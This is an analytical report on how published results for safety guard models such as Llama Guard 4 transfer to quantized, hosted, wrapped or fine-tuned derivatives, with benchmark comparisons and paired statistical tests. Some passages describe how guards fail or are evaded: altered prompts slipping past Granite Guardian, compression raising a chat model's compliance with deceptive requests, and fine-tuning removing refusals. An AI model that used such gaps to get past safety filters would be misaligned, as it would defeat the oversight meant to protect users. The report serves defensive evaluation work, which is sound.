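Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Scout. Scout's mathematics scores can't be converted into a guard's recall, but developers also needed the fix before they could fully quantize Llama Guard 4. Red Hat AI tested its 8-bit guard on vLLM 0.15.0 with bug fixes added, and notes that later versions probably include them. Someone who loads the same file in an unmodified copy of 0.15.0 runs the tested weights on different software, and can't learn this from a card that names only the model.

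A fault like this can change confident verdicts as well as borderline ones. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) studied image classifiers that different programs had converted to 8 bits. When conversion preserved accuracy, the original model's margin was a good guide to which answers had changed, but when conversion went wrong, confident answers changed too. A developer who retested a guard only on its least certain verdicts could therefore miss much of the damage.

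A quantization method can also fail outright with one particular model. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) gave harmful English prompts to five quantized versions of the chat model Gemma-7B. Four of them gave safe answers at a rate within a percentage point of the original's. The fifth, made with SmoothQuant, a method normally used at 8 bits, gave invalid answers 99.8% of the time. A handful of test prompts would have revealed this problem, which could not be predicted from the number of bits alone.

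### One model, many providers

A company that uses a guard model hosted by a provider may not know which version it is getting. The French government's model comparison site ran into this problem with general chat models, because some providers may serve versions quantized to 8 bits or less without saying so (*compar:IA*, 2026).

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted services that all offered gpt-oss-120b, the general model from which OpenAI made its larger safeguard model. Scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. That 9.5-point gap amounts to about three problems, because the competition has only 30. (The paper's introduction gives the gap as 12.5 points, but the scores here come from its table.) Scores on a programming test ranged from 80.5% to 86.2%.

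The programming gap and the models' output probabilities make chance a less likely explanation. The researchers compared each service's probabilities on 1,024 fixed prompts with those of a 16-bit reference service and scored the similarity out of 100. The 13 services in the 16-bit group averaged 99.7, while six that advertised 8-bit or "Turbo" versions averaged 92.1. Those six also scored 5.5 points lower on one mathematics test and 9.0 points lower on AIME. A customer could use this comparison to detect a change in precision, but would still need labelled messages to learn whether a guard had become stricter or more lenient.

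Larger differences can occur even when the weights and hardware are the same. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran several open models on five serving programs and found that changing only the program could move a benchmark score by up to 16.6 points. They traced the differences to speed optimizations and to default settings that vary between programs.

The decision models gave a different result, with new software changing fewer than 1% of answers, perhaps because they only score a fixed list of options. Pape and colleagues studied generated text, in which one different word early on can lead to a different answer. Llama Guard's verdict is a single word, so it is probably closer to the decision models. A guard such as gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning first and may be much more sensitive to the software. Neither study tested a guard, so both predictions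 are guesses.

Hosted services can also differ in ways that accuracy tests don't cover. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that providers of the same open model varied in how much text they accepted and how they reported errors. Because of either difference, a guard could miss context or fail to return a verdict. The researchers work for the company whose service supplied the data, and they say they did not establish whether the providers' answers were equally good.

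### Uneven effects on safety and other abilities

A provider or hobbyist who tests a compressed model at all may use a general benchmark, because those are easy to run. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) show in *Jagged Robustness* why the results can mislead. They compressed the chat model Qwen3-4B and used another model to judge its answers on four sets of 300 prompts.

| Share of prompts on which the model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
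|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Followed clear instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 82.3% |
| Handled ordinary user requests well | 66.0% | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| Complied with requests to deceive | 42.7% | 47.0% | 53.7% |
| Fulfilled requests it should refuse | 14.7% | 13.3% | 19.0% |

At 4 bits, the model followed clear instructions almost as well as before, but its rate of compliance with requests to deceive rose by 11 points, which is hard to attribute to chance with 300 prompts. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose by 4.3 points, which could easily be chance, and with another compression method, AWQ, that share fell to 11.0%. The model also did worse on ordinary requests, so the results don't show that safety always degrades first. Agnihotri and colleagues ran each test once, on one family of models, and found no clear difference between safety and general ability on multiple-choice questions.

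*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) covers 51 combinations of model and quantization. In ten of them, general quality held up but the model's refusals became materially worse, and a second judge model gave the same result for all ten. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found no measurable loss at 8 bits in any of five models, including in their refusal of harmful medical requests. At 4 bits, the effect depended on the model. BioMistral-7B was the worst affected even though it had been fine-tuned for medicine, so specialized training doesn't necessarily protect a model from the effects of quantization.

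All of these studies measured what chat models say, which is a different task from classifying messages. Still, the *Jagged Robustness* results for the smaller model suggest a risk for guards that explain their reasoning. At 4 bits, Qwen3-1.7B lost only about 3 to 5 points on three multiple-choice tests and gained 3 on a fourth. The software scored these tests by comparing the probabilities of the available answers. When the model wrote its own replies to harmful requests, the share that became repetitive text rose from 3% to 42%. A compressed guard could therefore do well in a test that compares the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", but often return nothing usable in a product that needs a written explanation and verdict.

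## How published guard results hold up when others run the tests

A score taken from an upstream test can't be more reliable than that test. Meta measured a recall of 69% for Llama Guard 4 on English text. Outsiders got lower figures for the same guard, with an average recall of 57% in Red Hat AI's run on 39 public datasets and 33% in a comparison of 14 guards. The homework company could put any of these three figures on its card and cite a source.

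### Three results for Llama Guard 4

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 English prompts from four public collections. They warn that large guards miss up to 75% of unsafe content, the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Llama Guard 4 missed 67%.

| | Meta | Red Hat AI | Harsh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | In-house set | 39 public datasets | 4 public datasets |
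| What the guard checked | Replies | Prompts and conversations | Prompts |
| What counts equally in the average | Each hazard category | Each dataset | Each prompt |
| Recall | 69% | 57% | 33% |
| False positive rate | 11% | Not given | 11% (calculated) |
| F1 | 61% | 67% | 47% |

The false positive rate in the last column follows from the recall and precision that Harsh and colleagues report. One of their charts implies 27%, but the accuracy in their tables fits only the lower figure. The rate matches Meta's, so the guard flagged harmless text about as often in both tests, but the number of harmful items it caught differed greatly.

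Most of that difference comes from one dataset. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments from the web, supplied 73% of the harmful prompts, and Llama Guard 4 caught only 22% of them. It caught 63% of those from BeaverTails, 92% from HarmBench and 93% from StrongREJECT. Without RealToxicityPrompts, Llama Guard 4's recall would have been 64%, close to Meta's figure.

The labels for RealToxicityPrompts came from software that scores a text's toxicity. Harsh and colleagues counted a text as unsafe if its highest score was above 0.5. When they lowered this cut-off to 0.3, Llama Guard 4's recall fell to 25%, and when they raised it to 0.7, recall rose to 50%, although the guard's verdicts hadn't changed. Each score was an average for the prompt and its continuation, but the researchers say they evaluated only prompts. If the guards saw only the prompts, some of their apparent misses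 were harmless openings to sentences that turned toxic later.

Policy differences also explain part of the gap. Llama Guard 4 has no category for profanity or general harassment, and it caught 12% of the profanity prompts and 19% of the general harassment prompts, compared with 81% for violence. But Meta's policy does cover hate, and the guard caught only 33% of the hateful prompts, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-4B caught 89%. Red Hat AI also measured low recall on two collections of hateful text, 48% on DynaHate and about 32% on ToxiGen. Llama Guard 4 therefore seems weak at detecting hate.

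The method of averaging matters as much as the data. The same verdicts from Harsh and colleagues' test give three very different recalls:

| What counts equally | Llama Guard 4's recall |
|---|---:|
| Each harmful prompt (the published figure) | 33% |
| Each of the eight harm categories | 42% |
| Each of the four datasets | 68% |

Red Hat AI averages a guard's scores over datasets, which gives HarmBench's 103 prompts as much weight as 31,583 from RealToxicityPrompts. Meta averages over categories, so defamation, intellectual property and elections together get 3/13 of the weight. Meta says these three may require up-to-date factual knowledge to judge, so an outside test without them could well be easier for the guard.

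Red Hat AI's average F1 is higher than Meta's (67% against 61%), even though its average recall is 12 points lower. As noted earlier, more than half of Red Hat AI's datasets probably contain only harmful items, which makes precision on them automatically 100% and raises F1.

When outsiders used the same source of prompts, their results were much closer. Red Hat AI and Harsh and colleagues both measured a recall of 92% on HarmBench. On BeaverTails, Red Hat AI measured 59% and Harsh and colleagues 63%. On StrongREJECT they measured 84% and 93%, but Harsh and colleagues had kept only about half of that dataset, dropping requests about disinformation and non-violent crime. The guard therefore seems to behave fairly consistently across labs, and most of the disagreement comes from which items the researchers choose and how they average the results.

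Data and averaging can't explain every low score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught only 37% of harmful prompts even with RealToxicityPrompts excluded. Harsh and colleagues wrote the policies it followed, so the result applies to the guard with those policies, and a developer with a better policy might do much better.

Qwen3Guard's top place also depends on how its answers are counted. It can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and the researchers counted "controversial" as unsafe. This gave it the highest recall of the 14 guards, 84%. If they had counted "controversial" as safe, its recall would have been 47% and it would have come tenth.

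### Tests built on another policy

Meta left competing guards out of its results because most of them follow different policies. That is a good reason to distrust a ranking, although the omission also lets Meta avoid being outscored. The same policy mismatch affects Llama Guard 4's results on tests written by others.

In *GuardSet-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards against rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including finance, education, cybersecurity and general regulation. The researchers used language models with weak safety training to write examples that broke a particular rule, then had each one rewritten as a harmless text on the same subject. The table compares Llama Guard 4 with a smaller guard from IBM.

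| Domain | Llama Guard 4, recall | Llama Guard 4, F1 | Granite Guardian 3B, recall | Granite Guardian 3B, F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cybersecurity | 75.9% | 83.5% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| Messaging on social media | 54.8% | 62.1% | 81.6% | 71.1% |
| Finance | 60.6% | 58.5% | 86.0% | 90.4% |
| Education | 23.1% | 33.5% | 84.4% | 80.0% |
| EU AI Act | 3.8% | 5.3% | 79.3% | 67.9% |

Llama Guard 4's 3.8% recall on the EU AI Act is compatible with Meta's 69%, because the act prohibits practices, such as subliminal manipulation, for which Meta's policy has no category. The education result is more useful to the homework company because that domain includes academic dishonesty, which Meta's policy also omits, and student privacy, which it partly covers. IBM's much higher score shows that a guard can detect these violations, so a school that cares about them has a reason to consider guards other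 than Llama Guard 4.

Kang and colleagues also tested the Llama Guard series on rules from Instagram, which Meta owns. Llama Guard 4 had an average F1 of 0.605 across 23 categories, close to the 61% Meta reported. The match is partly coincidence, because F1 depends on the mix of items, but it is consistent with the guard doing better on rules similar to those it was trained on.

About half of the items in *GuardSet-X* are harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67%. Llama Guard 4 exceeds that only in cybersecurity. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 44% to 53% in every domain and a precision of about 50%, which is what a coin toss would achieve. But its average F1 was higher than that of the 8-billion-parameter version (48.5% against 42.3%). Kang and colleagues cite this as evidence that smaller guards aren't always worse, though it is better evidence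 that guessing can raise F1.

Two of the researchers are affiliated with Virtue AI, an AI security company, but the study tested none of its guards. The study also appeared at NeurIPS under the name *PolyGuard*.

Researchers have tried several ways around mismatched policies. *AprielGuard* (2025), which introduces a guard of that name, compares models only on whether they label an item safe or unsafe, because their detailed categories are incompatible. This simplifies scoring but doesn't remove the mismatch, since a guard that allows swearing will still lose points on a dataset that labels swearing unsafe. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines 32,460 items from nine datasets and relabels them under one list of 15 categories. Language models check the labels, and people settle the difficult cases. The labels should be consistent with each other, though they may still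 conflict with a particular guard's policy.

*Bielik Guard* (2026) tested Polish-language guards by having human raters judge every text that any guard flagged, using each guard's own definition of unsafe. This measures each guard's precision fairly but gives less information about recall, because the raters never see harmful texts that every guard misses.

### New prompts and contamination

A guard can score too high if its training data included the test items or close copies of them, which is called contamination. Public datasets carry this risk because developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. To look for it, Young compared ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 newly written ones. (The comparison of templates described earlier used the same prompts.)

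Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its score dropped from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that contamination may make high scores on public benchmarks misleading, but acknowledges that the experiment can't prove it.

These accuracies aren't directly comparable, however. By Young's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. An untrained filter that let everything through would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Recall is a fairer comparison because it leaves out the harmless prompts, and Young's figures are detailed enough to estimate it.

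| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The recalls are ranges because Young doesn't report how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guard passed. LlamaGuard-3-8B's recall hardly changed, and it missed most harmful prompts in both sets. Its score fell 26 points because the new set had fewer harmless prompts, on which it could score well. Qwen3Guard's drop does reflect worse detection of harmful prompts, since its recall fell by at least 53 points.

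Contamination could explain that drop, but so could the difficulty of the new prompts. Young describes the public prompts as openly harmful and the new ones as requests with a plausible, legitimate context. A guard that had never seen either set could still do much worse on the new one. Some of the new prompts may be acceptable. One of Young's examples asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information), and many companies would want their chatbot to answer it. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard with a narrower policy could reasonably classify some of these prompts as safe.

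The new set is also small, with only ten prompts for several attack types. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points, which is larger than Granite Guardian's entire drop but far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's. Young also notes that the prompts may favour attack styles that were expected to succeed.

A better test for contamination would use new prompts that match the public ones in style and difficulty. A guard that had memorized the public prompts should do worse on the new ones, while one that had learned to recognize openly harmful requests should do about equally well on both.

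A guard with a small gap can still miss many harmful prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set. Kang and colleagues tested what appears to be the same guard on altered versions of prompts it originally flagged, and it let 93% of them through. WildGuard let through only 20%, although it lost 46 points of accuracy in Young's test.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. The detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* presents this as evidence of memorization. But protectai-v2 was built to detect prompt injection, and JailbreakBench's harmful items are mostly requests for dangerous or illegal help. An F1 of zero means that it correctly flagged none of them. A detector built for a different task would get the same score even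 if it had memorized nothing.

Some guards probably fit their developer's data too closely. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that QwenGuard, an image classifier unrelated to Qwen3Guard, scored 84.6 on its developer's benchmark but 43.6 on other safety tests. The paper attributes this to the labelling style and policy of QwenGuard's training data. This problem can arise without contamination, because a guard can learn a developer's labelling habits without having seen any test items. The same cause could explain why the original Llama Guard scored much lower on ToxicChat than on Meta's own test set.

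### Outside tests that supported developers

GuardBench is a collection of 40 datasets created at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 8B has the highest average F1 on its leaderboard, 86.4%, compared with 78.3% for Llama Guard 3 8B. IBM models also hold the next three places. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* presents the ranking as confirmation of the company's internal results, and one of the guard's developers says the team hadn't tested it on these benchmarks before.

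The results support IBM's claim well. IBM trained Granite Guardian 3.1 8B only on English safety data, yet it scored between 84.8% and 86.4% on German, French, Italian and Spanish prompts. Other versions of Granite Guardian did well in most domains of *GuardSet-X*, came third in Young's test and came fifth in the comparison of 14 guards. A developer's strong results can therefore hold up in other people's tests, even if the exact score and rank change.

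GuardBench can't rule out contamination, since only five of its 40 datasets were new when it appeared and the leaderboard doesn't show those five separately. A guard's training data may also include items from a dataset it hadn't been tested on. Five of the six scores in each average are for prompts, so a company that wants to filter replies should look at the separate column for replies, where Granite Guardian 3.1 8B has 86.2% and Llama Guard 3 8B has 77.4%.

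The leaderboard also includes Aegis-Guard Defensive, with an average F1 score of 82.2%, and its upstream model, the original Llama Guard, with 72.7%. Kang and colleagues found much larger gains, for example from 15.2% to 67.6% in education. In both tests, Llama Guard's score would understate Aegis-Guard's performance, but by very different amounts.

Red Hat AI used GuardBench's software for its 39-dataset run but averaged over individual datasets, while the leaderboard averages over six large collections of prompts and replies. Llama Guard 4's 67% in that run and Llama Guard 3's 78% on the leaderboard therefore don't show that the newer guard is worse. In Meta's in-house test, which used the same items for both guards, Llama Guard 4's F1 was 8 points higher on English text.

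Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (June 2026) reduces another source of disagreement by running each guard as its developer documents. The company tested the guards on 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest and published every instruction it used. Llama Guard 4 ran with its own template. For guards that need a policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard and ShieldGemma, Artificial Analysis wrote a broad one and used it for all three datasets.

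Those guards still had slightly different tasks. Granite Guardian's instructions included blocking attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules, while the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard didn't mention them. ShieldGemma's policy covered more than the four categories that Google advertises. None of the policies was written to match a particular dataset's labels, which avoids tailoring them to the test but means the scores partly reflect some mismatch between policies and labels.

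Artificial Analysis bases its main ranking on the average F1 over the three datasets, which differ greatly in their share of harmful items. About 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic, compared with 44% unsafe prompts in XSTest, so the same recall and false positive rate would give a lower F1 on ToxicChat. Artificial Analysis also reports recall and the share of safe content allowed, which are more useful to a company that knows which error it most wants to avoid.

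Artificial Analysis partnered with NVIDIA on the test, which included several NVIDIA guards, but says it did the analysis independently. Others can check the work using the published instructions. WildGuard may also have had an advantage, because the Allen Institute for AI created both WildGuard and WildGuardTest.

Meta's 69% may be too high for the homework filter if Meta's test items resemble its training data more than students' messages do. The 33% from Harsh and colleagues probably understates how well the guard does the task Meta trained it for, because so many of the prompts came from a dataset labeled under a different definition of harm. A school's definition may differ too. If the school wants the filter to stop swearing, the 12% recall on profanity is a better guide than Meta's average.

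## When an upstream result supports a claim about a derivative

Suppose the homework company decides that Meta's 69% is the fairest published recall for Llama Guard 4. That figure describes the guard as Meta ran it, so the company needs a reason to believe that its own filter, which uses a different template and reads the answer differently, would do about as well on the same test.

### Three positions

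People who would let the company inherit the result can argue that, if the weights are identical to Meta's, the copy has everything the guard learned in training. Moving 16-bit weights to other serving software changed fewer than 1% of answers in Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests. The upstream test may also be far larger than one a small company could run. If the company labelled 100 harmful student messages and the filter caught 69 of them, the 95% interval for its recall would run from about 60% to 78%. The recall measured in a large upstream test on similar messages could well be closer to the filter's true recall, even if the company's changes had shifted it by two points.

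The effort of testing and disclosure also matters. Chae and colleagues discuss the objection that compulsory disclosure burdens developers and crowds out more useful information. They reply that model cards are for technically capable readers, who can use the extra detail, but they still advise against overloading the template. If every hobbyist who compressed a guard model had to repeat Meta's evaluation, many would probably publish the file without a card.

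The argument for accepting only the company's own evaluation is that the school will use the whole filter, not just the weights. Small changes have also had large effects. The vLLM fault severely impaired a sound model, and a short round of training on harmless data stopped Granite Guardian from refusing. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, the researcher followed each program's documented instructions when converting the image classifier EfficientNet to 8 bits. The conversion changed 17% of its decisions with one program and 98% with another, a difference nobody could have predicted from the words "8-bit version".

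Developers may not know everything that has changed. Li and colleagues define a hosted model by its version, provider, interface, context length, price, speed, reliability and time of measurement, so a customer who knows only the model's name knows at most one of these.

But a test that the company ran itself can still be a poor one. Twenty prompts that an employee wrote in an afternoon would satisfy the strict rule but reveal very little about recall. The rule also excludes useful information. If the filter caught 40% of harmful messages in the company's test while Meta's own set-up caught 69% of the same messages, the developers would know to look for a fault in the wrapper.

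On the conditional view, upstream evidence applies to a derivative to the extent that someone has shown the two systems behave alike. The company can't assume that its wrapper is equivalent to Meta's set-up, but it can run both on the same messages and count how often the results differ. If there are few differences, it can rely on the upstream result without repeating the whole evaluation. This is the most defensible of the three positions because it accounts for the risk of hidden faults and still lets a small team use a large test. It works only if the developer measures the similarity instead of just listing the changes, however few they are.

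### A precedent in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already contains a conditional exemption of this kind. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, normally requires developers to have independent outsiders evaluate a model. Appendix 2 sets out when a developer can skip this because the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

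The developer first needs a safe reference model. This model must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared or have gone through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. If it qualifies through an assessment, the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the European Commission, must also have received a report on it. The developer must know enough about the reference model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safety measures. The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models, and about other models if they have all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. There must also be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

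The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer has worked through the ways in which the risk could arise and foresees no materially different scenario for the new model.
2. On light benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks must cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could materially increase the risk.

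Developers must add a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in their knowledge of the reference model. Each comparison applies to one risk and one version of the model. If the reference model loses its status, developers have six months to find another or complete the work they skipped.

Even this exemption requires some testing of the new model, since a developer can't meet the second condition with paperwork. Requiring risk-specific benchmarks is also sensible. When Agnihotri and colleagues compressed a chat model to 4 bits, its score for following instructions fell by one point, while its compliance with requests to deceive rose by 11.

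Applying the same reasoning to guards takes some care. The Code treats a low score as reassuring because a less capable model can do less damage, but a guard with a lower score lets more harmful messages through. A guard's derivative should therefore score at least as well as its upstream model. The homework company also has limited visibility into the upstream result, because it has Llama Guard 4's weights and template but not the test set on which Meta measured 69%. Finally, the Code accepts a model as a reference if it was on the market early enough, even without a documented assessment, but a guard that nobody has tested properly has no result for a derivative to rely on, however long it has been available.

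The chapter applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category for the most advanced models, and doesn't cover guards as such. Its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its obligations. It also excludes complete AI systems, such as a chatbot with a filter attached. The homework company has no legal duty to follow the chapter but can use it as a pattern.

The AI Act has a separate rule for people who modify general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, they have to document only the changes and the new training data. *Recital 109*, on the Future of Life Institute's site, states the same limit and suggests adding this information to the existing documentation. The Commission's interpretation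 isn't legally binding, but the Commission has had the power to enforce these obligations since August 2, 2026, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*.

Hardly any fine-tuned guard would come near that threshold. Computation is also a poor measure of how much a guard has changed, since Granite Guardian's collapse took very little of it. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a legal article, proposes a hybrid test for substantial modifications in which computation is only one part. Documenting a modification is still worthwhile because it shows the next developer what to check, but it doesn't replace the check.

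### What agreement between two guards guarantees

The simplest check is to give both guards the same messages and count how often their verdicts differ. If each guard either blocks or passes a message, this count limits how far apart their accuracies can be.

Whenever the two guards disagree about a message, exactly one of them is right. Let *b* be the number of messages that only the upstream guard gets right, and *c* the number that only the derivative gets right. Messages on which they agree add the same amount to both scores, so for *n* messages:

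change in accuracy = (*c* − *b*) ÷ *n*

disagreement rate = (*b* + *c*) ÷ *n*

The two guards' accuracies can't differ by more than the rate at which they disagree, because each disagreement changes the difference in their number of correct answers by at most one. If they disagree on 10 of 1,000 messages, their accuracies on those 1,000 messages are within one percentage point of each other. The company can establish this with unlabelled messages, because the limit holds whichever guard is right each time.

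Similarly, recall can't differ by more than the disagreement rate among harmful messages, and the false positive rate can't differ by more than the disagreement rate among harmless ones. To calculate these limits, the company must know which messages are harmful, and the overall disagreement rate can be a poor substitute. If 100 of the 1,000 messages are harmful and all ten disagreements fall among them, recall could drop by ten points while accuracy drops by only one. But the company needs to label only the ten disputed messages to learn how many harmful ones the derivative newly catches or misses.

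Two models with similar accuracy can still disagree often. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, give the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91%. They could disagree on only 1% of items if the second corrects a few of the first's errors and makes no new ones, or on 19% if they never make the same error. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that the disagreement rate between any two models cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, here 10% and 9%. A high disagreement rate need not mean a large change in accuracy, because gains and losses often cancel, as the compressed decision models showed.

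If the company finds no disagreements, the true rate may still be above zero. If the guards disagree on a share *p* of all messages of this kind, the chance that *n* randomly chosen messages contain no disagreement is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so this is the upper limit on the disagreement rate at 95% confidence.

| Messages checked | Disagreements found | Upper limit on the disagreement rate |
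|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.05% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

For recall, *n* is the number of harmful messages in the sample. If the company checks 1,000 messages and only 50 are harmful, recall could still differ by about six points even with perfect agreement on the sample.

These limits hold only for the kind of traffic the company sampled. From a thousand English questions about homework, it learns little about how the filter handles questions in Turkish or deliberate attempts to get past it. The limits also depend on the threshold, so the company has to repeat the check if it moves the threshold on either side.

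Matching Meta's set-up doesn't make up for a bad upstream result either. If Meta's set-up catches only a third of the harmful messages that students send, a perfect copy will also catch only a third. The company doesn't have Meta's test set, so it can compare the two systems only on its own messages. Close agreement there would show that the wrapper does what Meta's set-up would do for students, but not that either one catches 69% of the harmful messages students send.

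A random sample may also contain few borderline messages, where Shewale and colleagues found most reversed decisions. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* uses this pattern to check conversions. Before converting each model, the researcher picked the 200 inputs on which the original was least certain. All 46 conversions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions in the main test also changed at least one decision on these inputs. Conversions that changed no decisions in the main test changed none on these inputs either. With 200 random inputs, the same check missed two of the 40 faulty image conversions and two of the six faulty text conversions.

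A guard's developer could do the same with prompts that score close to the threshold. Such a set can reveal a problem, but it can't be used to estimate the disagreement rate on ordinary traffic, because the prompts aren't a random sample. The method also needs to be tested on guards, since the experiment covered only four image classifiers and one model that labels sentences as positive or negative.

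### A paired test with a margin

If the two systems disagree too often for these limits to be useful, the company needs labelled items. Suppose it collects 2,000 harmful messages and runs each through both Meta's original set-up and its own wrapper.

| | Wrapper catches it | Wrapper misses it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Upstream catches it | 1,340 | 40 | 1,380 |
| Upstream misses it | 24 | 596 | 620 |
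| Total | 1,364 | 636 | 2,000 |

Upstream recall is 1,380 ÷ 2,000, or 69.0%, and the wrapper's is 68.2%. The difference comes entirely from the 64 messages on which they disagree:

loss of recall = (40 − 24) ÷ 2,000 = 0.8 percentage points

The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from one sample to another, also depends mainly on those 64 messages:

standard error = √(40 + 24 − (40 − 24)² ÷ 2,000) ÷ 2,000 = 0.40 percentage points

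The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.02 to 1.58 points. It barely excludes zero, so the wrapper probably catches slightly fewer harmful messages. But if the company had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to two points, the wrapper would pass, because the whole interval lies below that margin.

Using the same messages for both systems makes the test much more precise. If the company had tested each system on a separate set of 2,000 harmful messages, the interval would have run from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of almost 4. The company would have needed about 13 times as many messages to match the paired test's precision.

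A small test that finds no significant loss doesn't show that the systems are equivalent. If, out of 100 harmful messages, two are caught only by the upstream set-up and one is caught only by the wrapper, the estimated loss is one percentage point. The confidence interval would include both zero and a loss of four points. To pass, the wrapper needs an interval that ends below the margin, which a tiny sample can't produce.

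The company has to choose the margin before it sees the results. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, the researcher registered a one-point margin for accuracy before the main runs. The homework wrapper would fail under a one-point margin for recall, and a developer who already knew the result would be tempted to choose a two-point margin. Choosing a margin is a judgement, like deciding what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing. Martino Lena argues that such judgements shape a model's safety and that developers should disclose them as decisions.

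No single margin suits every guard. For a guard with 69% recall, a two-point loss in recall raises the share of harmful messages it misses from 31% to 33%. For a guard with 97% recall, the same loss raises that share from 3% to 5%, so two thirds more harmful messages get through.

The total can also hide a serious loss in one category. If 100 of the 2,000 messages were about self-harm and the net loss of 16 fell entirely on those, recall on self-harm would have dropped by 16 points. The company should therefore set separate margins for the categories it cares about most, and include enough messages in each to test them. It also needs a second paired test on harmless messages, since a wrapper can preserve recall by blocking many more harmless ones.

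### The evidence each kind of derivative needs

How much testing a derivative needs depends on whether it is meant to give the same verdicts as the upstream model. Hosting and compression are meant to leave verdicts unchanged, so any disagreement may be a fault. Fine-tuning is usually meant to change verdicts, so disagreement alone doesn't show whether the derivative is better or worse.

| Derivative | Evidence needed to rely on the upstream result |
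|---|---|
| Hosted copy with the same weights, precision and template | Agreement check |
| Quantized copy | Paired test on harmful and harmless items |
| Wrapper with the same policy | Paired test of the final decisions |
| Same guard with a lower threshold | New false positive rate; upstream recall remains a minimum on the upstream test |
| Guard with a changed policy | Full evaluation |
| Fine-tuned guard | Full evaluation |

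A hosted copy may need only an agreement check. NVIDIA, for instance, could run Meta's example code and its own service on the same 3,000 varied messages and compare the results. Some disagreement is normal when the serving software changes. Fifteen disagreements would be a rate of 0.5%, with an upper confidence limit of about 0.8%. That would be good evidence that the service had loaded the right model correctly and was using it the same way as Meta's code.

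A customer can run this check too, by renting a machine for the reference copy. Li and colleagues write that claims about exact weights require evidence about those weights, which a provider's catalogue doesn't supply. They also count time as part of what defines a service, so an agreement check from March may not describe the service in June. The customer should repeat the check after any announced update, and occasionally when none has been announced.

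Compressed guards need labels as well, because compression can change several percent of verdicts even when accuracy stays about the same. The developer should test the exact file that users will download. Some 8-bit methods use a sample of inputs to set their scales. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, two versions of the image classifier ResNet-50 were made from the same model with the same program and instructions but different samples, and they disagreed on 3.44% of images. A result for one such file is therefore an inherited result for the other.

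If a wrapper keeps the same policy, the comparison should cover the final decision to block or pass, including how the wrapper handles unreadable output. The homework company would run Meta's template and its own on the same messages, as in the example above. If the wrapper fails, the messages that only the upstream set-up caught are a good place to start looking for the cause.

If a developer lowers a guard's threshold and its scores stay the same, the guard will still flag every message it flagged before. Recall on the same test can only rise or stay level, so the upstream recall remains valid as a minimum. The same is true if a developer adds a second guard and blocks a message when either one flags it. In both cases the false positive rate can also only rise or stay level, so the developer has to measure it again.

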